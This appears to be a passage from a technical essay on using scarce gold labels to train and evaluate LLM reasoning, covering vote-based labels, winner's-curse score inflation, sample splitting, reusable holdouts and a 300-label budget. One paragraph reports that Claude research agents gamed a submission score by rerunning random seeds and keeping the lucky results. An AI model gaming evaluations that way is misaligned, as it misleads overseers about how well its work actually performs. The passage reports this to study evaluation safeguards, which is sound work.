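Giving gold answers to a random fifth of the problems hardly changed the outcome, and training still collapsed. Training on that fifth alone worked better than also training on the problems whose answers came from voting.

Some labels are worth more than others. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 five times and 15 three times. If 15 is right, majority voting rewards the five wrong attempts, and a gold label reverses the update. If 12 is right, the label changes nothing. If both are wrong, the label cancels a harmful update, but there is no correct attempt to reward. Wang and colleagues measure a label's effect by the distance between the normalized rewards with and without it, which is 5.7, 0 and 2.8 in these three cases.

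Computing that distance requires the gold label, so their method predicts the distance with small classifiers trained on labels it has already collected. It keeps the votes that look reliable, collects labels where a wrong vote would do the most damage, and drops the remaining problems. Like disagreement sets, this puts labels where they would change the result. However, their stated goal was the performance of the best checkpoint (the best saved version of the model), and a user would need labels beyond the 20% to find it.

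Labels can also train a judge of the unlabeled data. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trained a small classifier on a few labeled examples to recognize valid reasoning, then trained a model on the unlabeled reasoning that the classifier rated valid with high confidence. This matched the accuracy of training with 10 to 15 times as many labels. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) combined verified rewards with scores from a strong judge model and gained 5 to 10 points on several reasoning tasks. The verified rewards made training more stable, and the judge's scores helped the model on related tasks. A strong judge has usually learned from human labels, so this result is weaker evidence about label-free training.

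The need for an anchor also varies by model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, only a model specialized in mathematics avoided failure during prolonged label-free training.

### Why the winner's score is too high

These experiments had plenty of other labels for measuring results. A user with only one small trusted set may be tempted to use it both to choose a labeling and to report that labeling's accuracy.

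Suppose 20 candidates are each right on 70% of the items, with unrelated errors, and the user scores them all on the same 50 random gold labels. Each should match about 35 labels, but luck typically moves a score by about three in either direction. The highest scorer matches 40.8 on average, or 81.6%. Choosing it does no harm, since the candidates are equally good, but its score overstates its accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points.

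The usual 95% interval does not correct for this. For a winner with 42 matches, it runs from 71% to 92%, which excludes the true accuracy. The winner gets at least 42 matches in 31% of such trials, whereas a single candidate picked in advance would do so in about 2%.

The inflation is smaller when candidates share mistakes, because a lucky set of questions then raises all their scores together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation would be about 8 points. If their errors were unrelated, using 200 labels would reduce it to about 6 points.

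### Sample splitting and the reusable holdout

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) traces this kind of error to standard statistics' assumption that analysts fix their questions before they see the data. Choosing a labeling by its score and then reporting that score breaks this assumption.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which the user divides the labels in advance, chooses with one part and scores the winner once on the other. Luck in the first part does not affect the second score, so the winner's expected score on the new labels is its true 70%. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that splitting gives clear guarantees but uses data inefficiently, because every new analysis needs its own part. Dividing 300 labels among six rounds leaves 50 for each, which gives a margin of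 error of about 13 points at 70% accuracy.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable holdout, which answers many questions from one set of labels by limiting what each answer reveals:

1. The user explores one set of labels freely, while a program keeps the holdout hidden.
2. For each question, such as how accurate a new labeling is, the program computes the answer on both sets.
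3. If the answers are close, the program returns the one from the open set, so the user learns very little about the holdout.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the holdout answer with random noise added. It does this only a limited number of times.

Checks therefore use up very little of the holdout when the two sets agree, and use it up mainly when they reveal that a result was luck. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size. However, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) found that even improved worst-case guarantees need extremely large samples to beat plain splitting, so splitting is the better choice with 300 labels.

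The theory is still useful for small sets, because part of the guarantee comes from keeping the replies short. Suppose a user audits five labelings on the same 150 gold labels, changing the method after each reply. If each reply is only "pass" or "fail", the replies can lead to at most 2⁵ = 32 different final labelings. If each reply gives the number of matches, there are 151⁵ (about 79 billion) possible sequences of replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the final labeling's score on those 150 labels overstates its accuracy by at most 15 points after pass-or-fail replies and 31 points after exact scores. The limit is 10 points for a single labeling fixed in advance. These are worst-case limits, but they are a good reason to hide the exact score until the end.

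The problem is more pressing when AI agents do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The agents could not see the gold labels, but they received a score for every submission, and they repeatedly tried different random seeds and kept the lucky ones. A limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work stopped this, but under looser limits the agents kept doing it and budgeted their submissions more carefully. Tests on new data were more revealing. They showed that the agents' best method, found on chat data, also worked on math and code, while another method worked on math but failed on code.

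### Spending 300 labels

Suppose a user has 10,000 claims to label, can get 300 gold labels, and has run several label-free methods. Grouping near-identical results leaves four candidate labelings.

A weak model's labels may be enough to decide which side of a probe means "true". In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, one of the agents' methods set the sign of a CCS probe by its agreement with such labels. If a probe is 80% accurate, the weak labels are 60% accurate and their errors are independent, the two agree on 56% of claims. Over 1,000 claims, that is enough to pick the right sign almost every time. The method fails if the probe and the weak labels make the same mistakes, so the result still has to be checked against the gold labels.

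The user then spends 100 gold labels on choosing and 200 on a final audit:

1. Draw 200 claims at random and set them aside, before comparing the candidates.
2. Pair the candidates. From the remaining claims, label 33 on which A and B differ and 33 on which C and D differ, and keep the better candidate from each pair.
3. Label 33 claims on which the two survivors differ, and keep the winner. This leaves one spare label.
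4. Fix the winning labeling, then compare it with gold labels for the 200 claims set aside.

If the best candidate is 10 points more accurate than each opponent and differs from it on 30% of the claims, it loses a given comparison 2.3% of the time. It has to win two comparisons, so it is chosen about 95% of the time. If the candidates are only two points apart, the choice is not much better than chance, but a wrong choice in a comparison then lowers accuracy by only two points.

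These labels cannot show how accurate the winner is overall. A winner that gets 22 of the last 33 right is right on about two thirds of the claims where the finalists differ. If those are 30% of all claims, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%, depending on how many it gets right where the finalists agree.

The next table compares this split with spending everything on one job, under the same assumptions and with a true accuracy of about 82%.

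| Labels for choosing | Labels for the audit | Chance of missing the best candidate | Margin on the winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | under 0.1% | no measurement |
| 100 | 200 | about 5% | about 5 points |
| 0 | 300 | 75% | about 4 points |

If the user moved the last 200 labels from the audit to choosing, the already small risk of a wrong choice would fall, but no labels would be left to measure the result. Moving the 100 choosing labels to the audit would narrow its margin of error by only about one point.

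Suppose the winner matches 164 of the 200 audit labels, for a measured accuracy of 82% and a 95% interval from 76% to 87%. The usual interval applies because the user drew these claims at random and had already fixed the labeling. The audit is large enough to rule out guessing but too small to distinguish 82% from 79%. There is also a 13% chance that it contains no example of a failure that affects 1% of the claims.

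The audit can also find mistakes that the choosing labels could not have found. Suppose all four candidates agree on 120 of the audited claims, and 12 of those shared answers are wrong. The user now knows that the candidates share a mistake on roughly 6% of all claims. If most of the 12 concern one subject, the user has good reason to collect more labels there. Only new labels can confirm the pattern, because the user found it by searching through the audit.

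If the winner had matched only 110 of the 200, the user should reject it. The audit labels could then help to train or choose a replacement, but they could not fairly measure its accuracy. A user who expects to need a second attempt can split the audit labels into two sealed sets of 100. This widens the interval for a measured accuracy of 82% to between 73% and 88%, but keeps one set untouched for testing the revised method.
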